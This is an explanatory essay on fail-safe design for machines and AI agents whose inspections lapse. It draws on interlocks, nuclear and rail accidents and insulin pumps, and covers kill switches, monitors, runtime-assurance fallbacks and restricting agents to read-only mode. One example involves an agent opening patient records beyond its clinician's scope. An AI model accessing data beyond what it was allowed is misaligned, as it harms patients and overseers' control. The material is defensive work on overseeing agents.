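# Fail-safe design for AI agents when inspection or recalibration lapses

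## What a stop triggered by a missed inspection guards against

Some cars in Iowa are legally required to have an ignition interlock, a breathalyser that keeps the engine off if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol. Iowa's current rule, the Iowa Administrative Code's *Ignition Interlock Devices* (2026), requires the manufacturer or its service agent to recalibrate each device at least every 60 days against a sample of known alcohol content. If 67 days pass without a recalibration, the device locks and the car will not start, even if the driver is sober and nobody has found a fault in the device.

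The lock is a small example of fail-safe design, which means building machines so that a failure leaves them in a condition where they do little harm. The arm of an old railway signal falls back to "danger" when its cable breaks, and a lorry's brakes clamp on when air leaks out of the line. Those safeguards respond to a broken part, whereas the lock responds to a missed check of the breathalyser. An automatic change to a safe condition because upkeep was missed is a *lapse-triggered stop*.

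The same problem arises with *AI agents*, which are AI models connected to tools or equipment so that their outputs become actions. People test an agent before they trust it with a job, but the test results become less reliable over time. Somebody has to decide what the agent and the equipment it runs should do if nobody repeats the tests.

### Faults that give no sign

The surrounding electronics can detect a dead sensor fairly easily because its signal disappears, but a sensor that has drifted is much harder to catch. Suppose a driver's breath contains 0.05 grams of alcohol per 210 litres, above Iowa's limit of 0.04, and the breathalyser reads 0.03. The device accepts this ordinary reading, and the car starts. Nothing inside the device could have revealed the error, since it has only its own sensor to go by. Someone has to test it with an outside sample of known strength. That comparison,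 with any correction that follows, is *recalibration*, and whoever does it is the *maintainer*, which may be a person, a company or, increasingly, another AI agent.

An *undetected failure* is a fault that stays hidden until an inspection or an accident reveals it. The term comes from process safety, where chemical plants rely on automatic systems that do nothing for months and then have to work immediately. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) classifies the random failures of these systems by their effect. Safe failures may shut the plant down unnecessarily, while dangerous failures may keep the system from acting when it is needed. Dangerous failures that the built-in diagnostics miss count as undetected. According to HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, the probability that one of these has occurred keeps growing until a test reveals the fault and somebody repairs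 it. A good test lowers the probability, which then starts to rise again.

How much a passed inspection lowers the chance of a hidden fault depends on the test. HSE has seen many tests that miss faults. For example, a canister of explosion-suppressing powder cannot be tested without destroying it, and some parts cannot be tested in the usual way while the plant is running. A passed inspection is therefore limited evidence that the equipment works, and that evidence goes out of date.

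A missed inspection is, by itself, very little evidence about a machine's condition. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to settle this in the 1980s, when reactor operators were shutting plants down unnecessarily because they had accidentally missed a routine test. The NRC's *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications* (1987), sent to all operators of light-water reactors, called it "overly conservative" to assume that equipment has stopped working because its test is late, since the vast majority of tests find the equipment in order. It described a late test as mainly a matter of "operability that has not been verified" and proposed allowing up to 24 hours to carry out the missed test before the rules forced a shutdown.

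This seems right, but the argument relies on a track record, so it works only for a plant where testing otherwise carries on and one test has been missed. If testing has ended altogether, the chance of a hidden fault keeps growing with no new results to add to the track record. The reason for the lapse also matters. If a technician mixed up the dates, the lapse is no evidence of a problem with the sensor, but a flood that kept the technician away may well have already reached the sensor. A lapse therefore removes evidence that all is well, usually without adding evidence of a fault. The reason to stop is that after a while nobody can put a sensible upper limit on the chance of a hidden fault.

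A passed inspection gradually becomes weaker evidence that a system works, so designers set time limits. The *validity period* is how long people accept the inspection as evidence, and the *grace period* is the extra time before the system changes state. In Iowa, these are 60 days and seven days. The sensor has to stay accurate through the grace period too, so *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013), a voluntary standard from the US road-safety agency NHTSA that many states build on, adds seven days to every period over which a laboratory tests whether a device holds its calibration.

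Iowa also allows an override that unlocks an overdue device for three hours. The device then accepts breath samples again, and the driver must still take the test. The state evidently prefers a test on an overdue device to no test at all.

The drawback of stopping after a missed inspection is the *false stop*, a stop made when nothing dangerous was wrong. Most cars that lock on day 67 probably have a sober driver and an accurate sensor. Many false stops can also happen at once. In March 2026, a cyberattack on the breathalyser company Intoxalock made calibration impossible and, according to Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026), left thousands of drivers unable to start their cars.

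### Measured danger, a person's order, or a lapse

A lapse is only one possible trigger for a stop, and discussions of AI shutdown tend not to distinguish between triggers. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and their co-authors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, groups kill switches with emergency shutdown systems as ways to quickly shut down a process that people believe is contributing to ongoing harm. Its industrial example is a safety system that halts a refinery or chemical plant process when it identifies hazardous conditions. For a designer, a pressure gauge that trips a valve and an official who orders a data centre offline are quite different, because they depend on different things working.

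A stop triggered by measured danger can be very fast and needs nobody present. But it is useless against a drifted sensor, because it relies on that sensor to detect the danger.

A stop ordered by a person, the usual meaning of "kill switch", works only if somebody notices the trouble, has the authority to act, and acts. The "stop button" that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems also needs somebody to press it. Feldgoise and colleagues list what that person would need to find out when an AI system is causing harm: where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to reach them. People may not act even without those difficulties. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running systems, describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February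 2026, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

A lapse-triggered stop needs only a clock and a rule that continued operation requires fresh evidence, so it works without a correct measurement or an alert bystander. If nobody acts, the machine stops, whereas with a kill switch it would keep running. This is the main advantage of a lapse-triggered stop, and also why it produces so many false stops. Its serious weakness is that it does nothing between inspections. If the sensor drifts on day two, the machine will run on bad readings until somebody checks it or the inspection deadline passes. A lapse-triggered stop therefore can't replace the other two kinds.

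The closest older mechanism is the dead man's pedal on a train, which applies the brakes when the driver's foot comes off. Its well-known weakness is that an incapacitated driver's body can hold it down, as happened in the 2003 accident at Waterfall, near Sydney, when the driver had a heart attack. Newer systems make the driver respond to a signal every minute or so, which a slumped body is less likely to do by accident. Software has two versions of the same idea. A *heartbeat* is a signal sent at regular intervals to show that the sender is still there. A *lease* is permission to act that expires at a set time unless somebody renews it.

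Heartbeats and lease renewals don't show that anyone has inspected the machine. A maintainer's computer can send a heartbeat every ten seconds for a year after the last technician left, and it can renew a lease automatically if its owner has set it up that way. Because a heartbeat is evidence about the sender rather than the condition of the machine receiving it, the stop has to depend on a record that somebody did the check.

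### When stopping is not safe, and when the checker breaks

Stopping a system can itself do harm. A system's *safe state* is the condition in which it does least harm if left unattended for a stated time. Disabling a car's engine is more or less harmless when the car is parked, but dangerous when it is in the fast lane. The Arkansas Department of Health's 2025 draft revision of its *Rules for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices* therefore has the device give 24 hours' warning and then disable the car only when it is not in operation.

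*Fail-safe* means designed so that a failure leads to a safe state, which requires that such a state exists and that the machine can reach it. An airliner in flight can't be made safe by switching it off, so its designers make the critical systems *fail-operational*, meaning that they must keep working through a fault. The usual method is to have several computers do the same calculation and use the majority result if one differs. This is expensive, and it protects less well against a lapse in inspection or recalibration than against a breakdown. If three sensors depend on the same technician and the technician misses a visit, all three go out of date on the same day, and they may all have drifted the same way.

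Equipment may have a *fallback mode* between full operation and a stop, in which it does less and does not rely on the part whose inspection has lapsed. Whether a good fallback mode is possible depends on the equipment, and somebody has to build and test it in advance.

Designers also have to choose what happens when the checker itself fails, for example when a car's breathalyser breaks. A checker that withholds permission when it fails is *fail-closed*, and one that grants it is *fail-open*. The Arkansas Department of Health chose fail-closed, so the car won't start if the sensor has failed or the voltage is wrong. The draft confusingly calls this "fail-safe". Fail-closed designs are often safe, but an electronic door that stays locked when its controller fails is fail-closed and dangerous in a fire.

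Experts on ignition interlocks have disagreed about whether a faulty device should let the car start. When NHTSA revised its specifications, it proposed that any emergency override should be unavailable while the device was malfunctioning. LifeSafer, a manufacturer, replied that from a service standpoint "this is exactly when an override should be allowed". Another manufacturer, Consumer Safety Technology, opposed overrides altogether because they would give a drunk driver "one free pass to drive drunk". The agency left the decision to the states. LifeSafer was worried about customers stranded by a fault they didn't cause, while Consumer Safety Technology was worried about everyone else on the road. Engineering can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on who gets hurt by each kind of mistake, and how badly.

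### What changes when the machine is an AI agent

When a language model gives a wrong answer in a chat, it misinforms somebody, who may still catch the mistake. If the same model is connected to a pump, its mistake makes the pump move the wrong amount of water. Perez describes agents as combinations of language models with sensors, tools, actuators (the motors and valves that move things), credentials and human users, so much besides the model can go out of date.

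Recalibrating an AI agent means repeating the tests that justified its use. Instead of a known gas sample, the maintainer gives the agent a set of situations for which people have already established the right action, then compares the results with the original ones. If the agent falls short, somebody has to change its instructions, retrain it or replace it, and then run the tests again.

The comparison with a sensor is useful up to a point. A sensor usually drifts gradually and in one quantity, so a few reference samples can reveal a lot about its accuracy. An agent can be right in every situation tested and badly wrong in one that nobody thought to include, so HSE's complaint about incomplete tests applies even more strongly to agents. An agent can also change all at once, when its supplier updates the model or someone connects a new tool. For breathalysers, which have a milder form of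 this problem, the NHTSA specifications call for additional testing after any change that could affect a device's performance, potentially including a software change, and require the device to track changes to its measuring software. An agent's validity period should likewise end at the next significant change, even if it has weeks left to run.

An agent may itself be subject to inspection, which lapses when nobody repeats its tests. It may also be the maintainer that inspects pumps, sensors or other agents, and those inspections lapse if it goes silent or loses access. If an agent's own tests are overdue, every inspection it has signed since they came due is less reliable, so a single lapse can weaken the evidence for a whole site while all the individual records still look current.

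In a hypothetical example, a small town's waterworks is unstaffed for most of the week. An AI agent sets the chlorine dose based on a sensor that measures chlorine in the treated water. Every 30 days, a technician recalibrates the sensor against a trusted measurement. The agent also monitors the dosing pump and reports faults, so it helps maintain the system and also needs inspection itself.

If the agent aims for a reading of 1 milligram of chlorine per litre and the sensor drifts until it reads half a milligram too high, the agent sees 1.5, concludes that there is too much chlorine, and cuts the dose until the reading returns to 1. The water now contains half the chlorine it should. The screen still shows the target value, and will continue to if the drift gets worse, because the agent keeps adjusting the dose to hold it there. The better the agent does this, the harder it is to detect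 the drift from the readings. The agent might notice that the pump is using less chlorine than last month, but a change in the incoming water could also explain that. If the sensor drifts the other way, the agent will overdose the water while the screen still shows the target value.

On day 31 the technician has not come. By the NRC's reasoning, the sensor is probably fine. If the agent keeps dosing and the sensor is wrong, people may fall ill from water with too little or too much chlorine. Locking the pump, as Iowa locks the car, would be fail-closed but not fail-safe, because the town would get water with no disinfectant, which may also make people ill.

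## Choosing the state to fail into

The waterworks needs a fail-safe state between carrying on as before and locking the pump. To find it, a designer can start by listing what the system holds back and what it sustains. A parked train's brakes hold back the train, and a reactor building holds back radioactive steam. A ventilator keeps a patient alive, and a cold store keeps food edible. Some systems use the same part for both jobs, which causes trouble because the position that holds one thing back may cut off something else.

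For each item on the list, the designer asks what happens if the system stops now, and what will have happened after an hour and after a week. The first question identifies harm from the stop itself, such as a car losing its engine in the fast lane. After an hour, lost heat, air pressure or battery charge can matter, and after a week, supplies can run out. The system stopped because somebody didn't turn up, so the designer can't count on that person to come within the week and deal with the effects.

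| What stops | Now | After an hour | After a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A parked car's ignition | No harm | No harm | The driver is missing work |
| An insulin pump | No harm yet | Blood glucose is starting to climb | Probably fatal without insulin from elsewhere |
| Cooling for a reactor that has just shut down | The fuel is still giving off heat | Water around the fuel is boiling away | The fuel has melted |
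| A waterworks' chlorine pump | Water in the tank is still treated | Untreated water is mixing into the tank | The town is drinking water with no disinfectant |

A full stop is enough if the risks are tolerable both while the machine shuts down and for as long as it must stay at rest. A machine that is harmless at rest but dangerous while shutting down needs an ordered stop, in which its parts shut down in a set sequence. If no resting state stays harmless for long enough, the machine needs a fallback mode.

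### Ways to bring a machine to rest

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, so the machine comes to rest without control. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows under control, and cuts it once the machine is still. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but leaves the power on afterwards.

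The best category depends on the machine. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time after a category 0 stop, but a category 1 stop can use the motor to brake it. If a robot arm is holding an engine block over a bench, cutting the power may drop the block unless a mechanical brake holds the arm. A category 2 stop would hold the block steady as long as the motor, its controller and the power supply keep working. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, which makes sense because a fault can turn any remaining power into movement.

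Category 2 is also a poor choice for a missed inspection, because the machine may have to hold its position for weeks with nobody checking the parts that hold it. Category 1 usually fits better, because a missed inspection is rarely an emergency. The machine's controller can store the deadline long in advance, let the machine finish its current job, and block the next one, much as an ignition interlock keeps a car from starting but doesn't cut the engine on the road.

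A chemical plant needs the same care across many machines at once. Suppose a pump slowly feeds one liquid into a vessel containing another, and the two react and give off heat. A stirrer mixes them, and cooling water carries the heat away. If a stop cuts power to everything, the feed stops, but so do the stirrer and the cooling. The liquid already in the vessel keeps reacting, and the trapped heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat. Unmixed liquid may also settle into a layer and react all at once when somebody restarts the stirrer.

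The plant has to close the feed first, keep stirring and cooling until the reaction has finished, and only then stop the rest. If the compressed air that moves the valves fails, one spring should close the feed valve and another should open the cooling valve. When an AI agent runs such a plant, the shutdown sequence should be in the plant's own control system, where it will still work if the agent has crashed or lost its permission to act.

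### Two safe states that failed

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake shut down unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and unit 1 had a system called an isolation condenser to remove that heat. Steam rose from the reactor through pipes in a tank of cold water, condensed, and ran back by gravity, so the system needed no pump.

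The pipes passed through the reactor's containment wall, so a break in one could have released radioactive steam. The designers fitted isolation valves and a circuit that closed them if it detected a break. The circuit also closed the valves if it lost its control power, because without power it couldn't detect one. This fail-closed design was sensible for the danger they had in mind.

Then the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment. The Japanese government's investigation committee concluded that the loss of control power had triggered the signal to close the valves, and that the condenser had almost completely stopped cooling the reactor. The operators had been opening and closing one valve from the control room to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and it happened to be closed when the power failed. When some battery power came back that evening, they reopened it, but the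 valves inside the containment, which they couldn't operate, still restricted the flow. Staff in the plant's emergency centre believed for hours that the condenser was working.

The valves had to both contain steam and keep the reactor cooled, but the designers chose their resting position only to contain steam. No single resting position could have handled both a leak and a loss of cooling. A separate battery for the valves might have helped, as might a rule requiring positive evidence of a leak before the valves closed when the reactor had no other cooling. Either would have cost money and introduced its own faults, but designers have no reason to consider such measures until they have identified both dangers.

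The other accident took about an hour to develop. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set seven hand brakes and left the lead locomotive running so its compressor would maintain pressure in the locomotives' air brakes. Canada's Transportation Safety Board later estimated that holding the train without the air brakes required at least 17 hand brakes, and possibly as many as 26.

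That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put it out and shut the engine down, as the railway's instructions required. With the compressor off, the air slowly leaked away. Unlike a lorry's brakes, the locomotives' brakes needed air pressure to stay on, and the engineer had not set the separate automatic brakes on the cars. About an hour later the train rolled down into the town, derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people.

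Anyone considering only the immediate danger would have shut down that engine, since a burning locomotive is plainly more dangerous with its engine running. But the parked train depended on a running engine, even though it appeared to be at rest. The locomotive had a safety device that could have braked the whole train when the power went off, but the Board found that it wasn't wired to do so. A designer should therefore work out what each safe state uses up, whether that is air, electricity or somebody's attention, and what happens when it runs out. Hand brakes use up nothing, which is why the number of them mattered so much.

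### Missed recalibration in an insulin pump

Some equipment has no safe resting state. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and need a steady background supply, known as *basal* insulin, plus extra at meals. Without insulin they can become dangerously ill within hours, while too much can lower their blood glucose until they lose consciousness. A pump that doses them automatically therefore can't safely switch off when its sensor is overdue for a check, or keep dosing from that sensor's readings as if they were still reliable.

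Medtronic's MiniMed 670G was the first pump of this kind that US regulators approved. In automatic mode, it adjusts basal insulin using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin, and the wearer enters meals. The wearer also maintains the system by regularly calibrating the sensor against a drop of blood from a fingertip. Medtronic's *About Auto Mode* allows at most 12 hours between calibrations and recommends three or four a day.

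Medtronic's *Safe Basal* describes an insulin pump that stops using its glucose sensor when the calibration expires and instead delivers insulin at a constant rate based on the wearer's past use. The pump also does this when there are other signs that the sensor may be wrong, such as a fingertip reading that differs from the sensor's by 35% or more, or four hours of delivery at the maximum dose. If the wearer hasn't dealt with the problem after 90 minutes, the pump switches to manual mode, where it follows a preprogrammed schedule of basal rates and the wearer takes over the adjustments.

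A missed calibration never cuts off the insulin. Each stage depends on less equipment than the one before. The constant rate needs no sensor, and manual mode needs neither the sensor nor the dosing algorithm, but it needs a capable person. That person is always present and has usually had some practice, since new users start in manual mode.

A fallback can go out of date. The manual schedule may be months old, and the wearer's needs may have changed unnoticed while the automatic mode adjusted for them. The 670G's successor, the 780G, warns the wearer if the schedule would deliver much more insulin than they typically need.

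The 780G also has an optional setting that stops all insulin and sounds an alarm if the wearer hasn't pressed a button for a chosen number of hours. Someone who hasn't touched the pump all day may be unconscious from low glucose, which more insulin would make worse. The pump's gentler response to a missed calibration makes sense because the wearer is probably busy.

#### How often the pump falls back

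Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, followed 105 children aged 7 to 13 for three months with the automatic mode available. The pumps left automatic mode an average of 5.8 times per child per week, mostly because of prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration. No child had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis, the acid build-up that follows a lack of insulin, during those three months. This is encouraging evidence that the fallback is safe, but the trial required an adult to be with each child at night, and many users have less help.

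The later system did much better. Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022) tested it on 157 people aged 14 to 75 in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* and counted 1.2 exits from automatic mode per person per week. Of those, 0.3 (roughly one every three weeks) happened because the fallback timed out without a calibration. Another 0.3 were the wearer's choice, and 0.2 happened after a sensor expired. Participants spent about 95% of their time in automatic mode.

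The two trials are not directly comparable because their participants differed in age, and in the later trial adolescents had 1.6 exits a week while adults had 1.1. But both trials used the same sensor, the Guardian Sensor 3, so a better sensor can't explain the improvement. Medtronic had redesigned the algorithm to leave automatic mode less often.

According to Bassi, Franzone and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, the 780G goes to manual mode only after losing the sensor signal for more than four hours. Its predecessor's limit was 90 minutes, so a wearer who slept through an alarm at three in the morning would have been in manual mode by half past four. The longer limit matters because about a quarter of the exits in Carlson and colleagues' trial happened overnight.

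Exits in ordinary use seem to match those in the later trial. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, which covers 4,120 users, reports 0.9 exits a week, of which the system triggered 0.4 and the users 0.5.

#### People who gave up

Frequent fallbacks can drive people to abandon a system even when each one is harmless. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) describes a study by the nurse Cari Berget and her colleagues of 92 young people who started on the 670G. Within six months, 28 of them had stopped using automatic mode, and 21 of those had also stopped using the glucose sensor. Across the whole group, time in automatic mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% at six months. Berget attributed this to the "high workload" that users felt the system required.

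Adults also gave up on automatic mode. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) tracked 79 people aged 9 to 61, of whom 26 had stopped using it after a year. Sixteen of the 26 blamed sensor problems. The others mentioned trouble getting supplies, fear of low glucose, sports, or a preference for injections. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* found a lower rate, with 10 of 71 children stopping, but time in automatic mode also fell in that study, from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months.

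None of these studies had a comparison group with fewer alarms, so nobody knows how many of the people who quit would have stayed if the pump had interrupted them less often. The sensor complaints also include inaccurate readings and lost signals, which the calibration deadline does not cause. Still, the pattern fits what users said. The review *Closed-loop systems* lists sensor error alerts, the work of calibrating and excessive alarms among the main reasons for quitting.

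The first weeks may be the hardest. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, a study of children new to hybrid closed-loop insulin pumps, exits from automatic mode fell from 8.4 a week in the first two weeks to 4.2 a week in the third month. Many people probably decide whether they can tolerate a device well before the third month.

Lal and colleagues found that people who spent more time in automatic mode had better long-term glucose levels. If that relationship is even partly causal, a pump that falls back too readily can leave its users worse off overall, even though each fallback was the cautious choice. A designer should therefore estimate how many times a week the fallback will start and consider whether users will tolerate it.

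#### Designing the inspection away

Designers can also remove the need for the inspection. The 780G can use a newer sensor, the Guardian Sensor 4, which Bassi and colleagues say needs no fingertip calibration. Allen and Gupta (2019), in *Current Diabetes Technology*, describe two earlier factory-calibrated sensors from competitors, the FreeStyle Libre and the Dexcom G6.

The manufacturer inspects the sensor once and gives it a short working life, so the wearer no longer has to inspect it repeatedly. The wearer replaces the Guardian Sensor 4 after seven days, the G6 after ten and the Libre after fourteen. A wearer can still miss the replacement date, but one job a week is much easier to keep up than two a day.

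Replacing a part instead of recalibrating it works when the part is cheap and drifts little over its short life. It works less well for an AI agent. Replacing an agent with a fresh copy clears whatever has built up in its memory and settings, which may be worth doing. But the copy has the same faults as the original, and if the site or the agent's tools have changed since the tests, the copy is no better suited to those changes.

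#### When the fallback starts at a bad moment

A fallback begins from whatever situation the system was in when something went wrong. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* describes two adults who had episodes of severe low glucose about an hour after a lost wireless connection interrupted automatic control. In both cases, the algorithm had already suspended insulin because it predicted low glucose. Extra exercise probably contributed to one episode, and an accidental overdose while changing the pump's tubing probably contributed to the other. Both people recovered. Two cases with other likely causes provide little evidence about how risky the fallback was, but they are a reason to test it from a bad starting point as well as a normal one.

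One remedy is to back up a complex controller with a simple protection. Musolino, Allen and colleagues (2019) described the protocol for a six-month trial in children and adolescents, in which a smartphone ran the insulin-dosing algorithm. If the phone failed or went out of range, the pump would return to its preprogrammed insulin delivery within 30 minutes. The pump's own low-glucose feature could still suspend insulin without the phone, as long as the pump had sensor readings.

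### Agents halfway through a task

Stopping an AI agent is often harmful because it can leave a task half finished. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. It copies the records, deletes the old ones, and then connects the website to the new database. If it halts between the last two steps, the website is still connected to the old, empty database. The company would have been fine if the agent had either finished or never started.

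The same thing can happen when an agent stops after changing a server's password but before updating the copy stored in the program that logs in to it, or after taking money from one account but before paying it into another. Humans leave jobs half done too, but they usually remember where they were. A stop triggered by a lapse makes the problem more likely, because its timing depends on the calendar and not on what the agent is doing.

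Databases have a partial solution in the *transaction*, a group of changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, applies the idea to agents. The language model proposes actions, and a separate layer checks them, carries them out, and either commits the results or rolls them back.

Many useful actions have effects outside any single database, and the best available remedy for these is a *compensating action*, such as refunding a payment or cancelling an order. This may not fully undo the step, since the customer may have gone overdrawn before the refund arrived. Some actions, such as sending an email or releasing a chemical, have no remedy. It makes sense to leave these until as late in the task as possible and to check that the agent's permission is still valid just before each one.

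Nowaczyk recommends that actions be *idempotent*, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. For example, if every payment request carries a unique code, the bank's software can detect and ignore a repeat. Whoever resumes the task after a stop can then safely repeat the last step without knowing whether it went through.

Undoing completed steps is an action, so something must still have permission to act after the stop. It probably shouldn't be the agent, because its tests are overdue and it might improvise. A fixed program can instead follow a log of the completed steps and a prewritten list of remedies. This is the software version of a category 1 stop, in which the power stays on until the machine has come to rest. Better still, the agent's software can compare the expected length of each task with the time left before the tests expire, and not start a task that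 won't finish in time.

#### Read-only mode and handing over

Once an agent has reached a clean stopping point, it can often still do something useful. In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) propose restricting a misbehaving agent to reading or searching. In their example, a hospital's agent tries to open the records of patients not under the care of the clinician using it. Under the fallback, the agent can still summarise the charts it is allowed to see and quote medical guidelines, but it cannot make new queries or change any data. More serious problems lead to stronger measures, from slowing the agent's tool use to pausing it, isolating it and finally shutting it down permanently.

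Khan and colleagues give a plan for testing this scheme but no results, so there is little evidence for it yet. The scheme also responds to bad behaviour rather than to a lapse. But its restricted modes would suit a lapse quite well, because an agent with overdue tests is probably still working, and discarding all its output would be wasteful.

Read-only mode has two limits. First, people may act on what the agent tells them, so a wrong summary can still hurt a patient. The agent's output should therefore carry a clear warning that its tests are overdue. Second, if an agent controls something continuously, switching it to read-only mode is the same as stopping it, and whatever depended on it needs another controller.

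That controller may be a person. Nowaczyk's main example is an agent that looks after the batteries in a fleet of driverless service vehicles. If one of its safety checks fails, the system takes no action on the vehicle, writes a short explanation and immediately passes the case to a human. This is reasonable when someone is available who knows what to do, as the wearer of an insulin pump usually does. It is much less reassuring after a lapse, because the person who should take over may no longer be there. A robotaxi that stops in traffic to wait for remote help, for example, blocks the road until help arrives.

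#### A simple controller in reserve

If no person is available to take over, a simpler machine may be. In a design engineers call *runtime assurance*, a complex controller does the work while a simple one stands by. The simple controller is small enough to check thoroughly, even though the complex one may be too complicated to verify fully. A simple monitor watches the system and hands control to the simple controller before the complex one can cause an accident. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed a well-known version called the Simplex architecture.

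The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the failure. Suppose an AI agent fills a water tank, and the simple controller can only close the inlet valve, which takes 30 seconds. If the water can rise by up to 1 centimetre a second, it may rise another 30 centimetres while the valve closes. Even with a perfectly reliable valve, the monitor must therefore switch controllers when the water is still at least 30 centimetres below the rim, and earlier if its readings may be wrong or late.

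To handle a lapse, the designer can add a second trigger that makes the monitor switch to the simple controller when the agent's tests expire. This switch is easier than the emergency one because the tank will usually be nowhere near full. The simple controller will probably perform worse than the agent, perhaps wasting water or energy, but it can run for a long time without anyone having to trust the agent.

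The arrangement fails if the simple parts depend on whatever has lapsed. Even a verified program will act on the wrong water level if its level sensor has drifted. The valve also needs inspection, and it may have sat unused for months while the agent was in control. Designers should trace each sensor, valve, network link and person that a fallback relies on, and rule out any fallback that depends on the lapsed part.

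### The waterworks on a fixed dose

The waterworks can have two different lapses, which need different fallbacks. If the agent's tests are overdue but the chlorine sensor was recently calibrated, a simple controller can take over, and the town may notice no difference. The controller raises the dose when the sensor shows low chlorine and lowers it when the sensor shows high chlorine, within fixed limits.

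On day 31 the lapse is in the sensor, which rules out any controller that relies on it, however simple. The remaining option is a fixed dose, in which the pump adds the same amount of chlorine to every litre of water regardless of the sensor reading. It works like the constant rate in the insulin pump.

The fixed dose should come from the days just after the last recalibration, when the sensor was most trustworthy. Suppose the agent was then adding 1.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Matter in the incoming water used up 0.8 of this, leaving the intended 1 milligram. The sensor now reads half a milligram too high, so the agent has cut the dose to 1.3, which leaves only 0.5. Freezing the pump at its present setting would make this mistake permanent, so the fixed dose should be 1.8.

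If the incoming water hasn't changed, that restores the full milligram. But a storm may wash soil into the river, so that the water uses up 1.4 milligrams of chlorine instead of 0.8. That leaves only 0.4, and a fixed dose won't make up the difference. Somebody therefore has to test the treated water by hand every day with a colour-change chlorine kit. A caretaker could learn to do this and to adjust the dose in small steps within set limits.

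The agent can stay on in read-only mode, where it reminds the caretaker about the hand test and records the result next to the sensor's reading. If the kit shows 1 milligram and the sensor shows 1.5, the technician will know what to look for. The agent shouldn't set the dose, even from the hand test results, unless somebody has tested it at that job.

The caretaker's visits can lapse too. If the daily tests also stop, the pump should probably keep adding the fixed dose, with a mechanical limit to prevent a large overdose, while the water company tells residents to boil their water. Closing the intake would leave the town with only the water in its storage tank, which might last a day. After that, there would be none for drinking, toilets or fire hoses.

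## Setting the validity period and the moment to stop

When its sensor is overdue for inspection, the waterworks can fall back on a fixed chlorine dose with a daily hand test. It doesn't yet have a reason for inspecting every 30 days, or for choosing a particular day to switch to the fallback. Both choices depend on how quickly a hidden fault becomes likely and how much harm it would do compared with the fallback.

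### How the chance of a hidden fault grows

Suppose the chlorine sensor has the same small chance of drifting out of tolerance every day. Call this chance λ (lambda), and suppose that a drifted sensor stays wrong, without any sign, until somebody checks it. The chance that the sensor is still accurate is 1 − λ after one day, (1 − λ)² after two days and (1 − λ)^t after t days. For small λ, that last figure is very close to e^(−λt). So the chance of a hidden fault t days after a good inspection is

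p(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

If λ is 0.001 per day, meaning one drift every thousand days on average, p reaches 3% on day 30. p rises almost linearly over so short a time, so its average over an interval of T days is about half its final value, or λT/2, which is 1.5% for the waterworks. Each successful recalibration resets p to zero, so a graph of p over several months has a sawtooth shape.

Engineers who work with IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, use the same result for a single safety device. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand interpret the average as either the chance that the device can't respond when something goes wrong or the share of time it is out of action. The second interpretation suits a sensor in constant use. With an inspection every 30 days, the town would get wrongly dosed water for five or six days in an average year without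 anyone knowing at the time.

When a technician finds a drifted sensor, it has been wrong for about half the interval on average, which here is 15 days. Recalibrating it doesn't deal with the water that people have already drunk. Likewise, if an AI agent fails a retest, somebody should review what it has done since it last passed.

The formula needs a value for λ, and one site's records are a poor source because most inspections find nothing. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, a device with two dangerous hidden failures per million hours, tested once a year, would pass about 56 tests before failing one. An installation with 25 such devices would see a failure about every second year, so its operators would learn about the failure rate much faster.

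The waterworks' sensor would pass about 33 monthly inspections for each one it failed. After 33 passes in a row, the operator could only say with 95% confidence that λ was below about 0.003, three times the assumed value. A small waterworks should therefore use pooled records from many sensors of the same type, and treat the estimate of λ as rough.

#### Choosing the interval

More frequent inspections reduce the time spent with a hidden fault, but they also cost more. Suppose inspections happen every T days and cost 45 each, faults occur at a rate of λ = 0.001 per day, and each day of running on a bad sensor does harm h = 100, in the same units as the inspection cost. The average daily cost is then 45/T for inspections plus λhT/2 for undetected drift. At 30 days each part is 1.5, for a total of 3. At either 15 or 60 days the total is 3.75.

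In general, the interval with the lowest total cost is √(2I/λh), where I is the cost of an inspection. Because of the square root, misestimating λ by a factor of four changes this interval by only a factor of two.

### Inspections that miss faults

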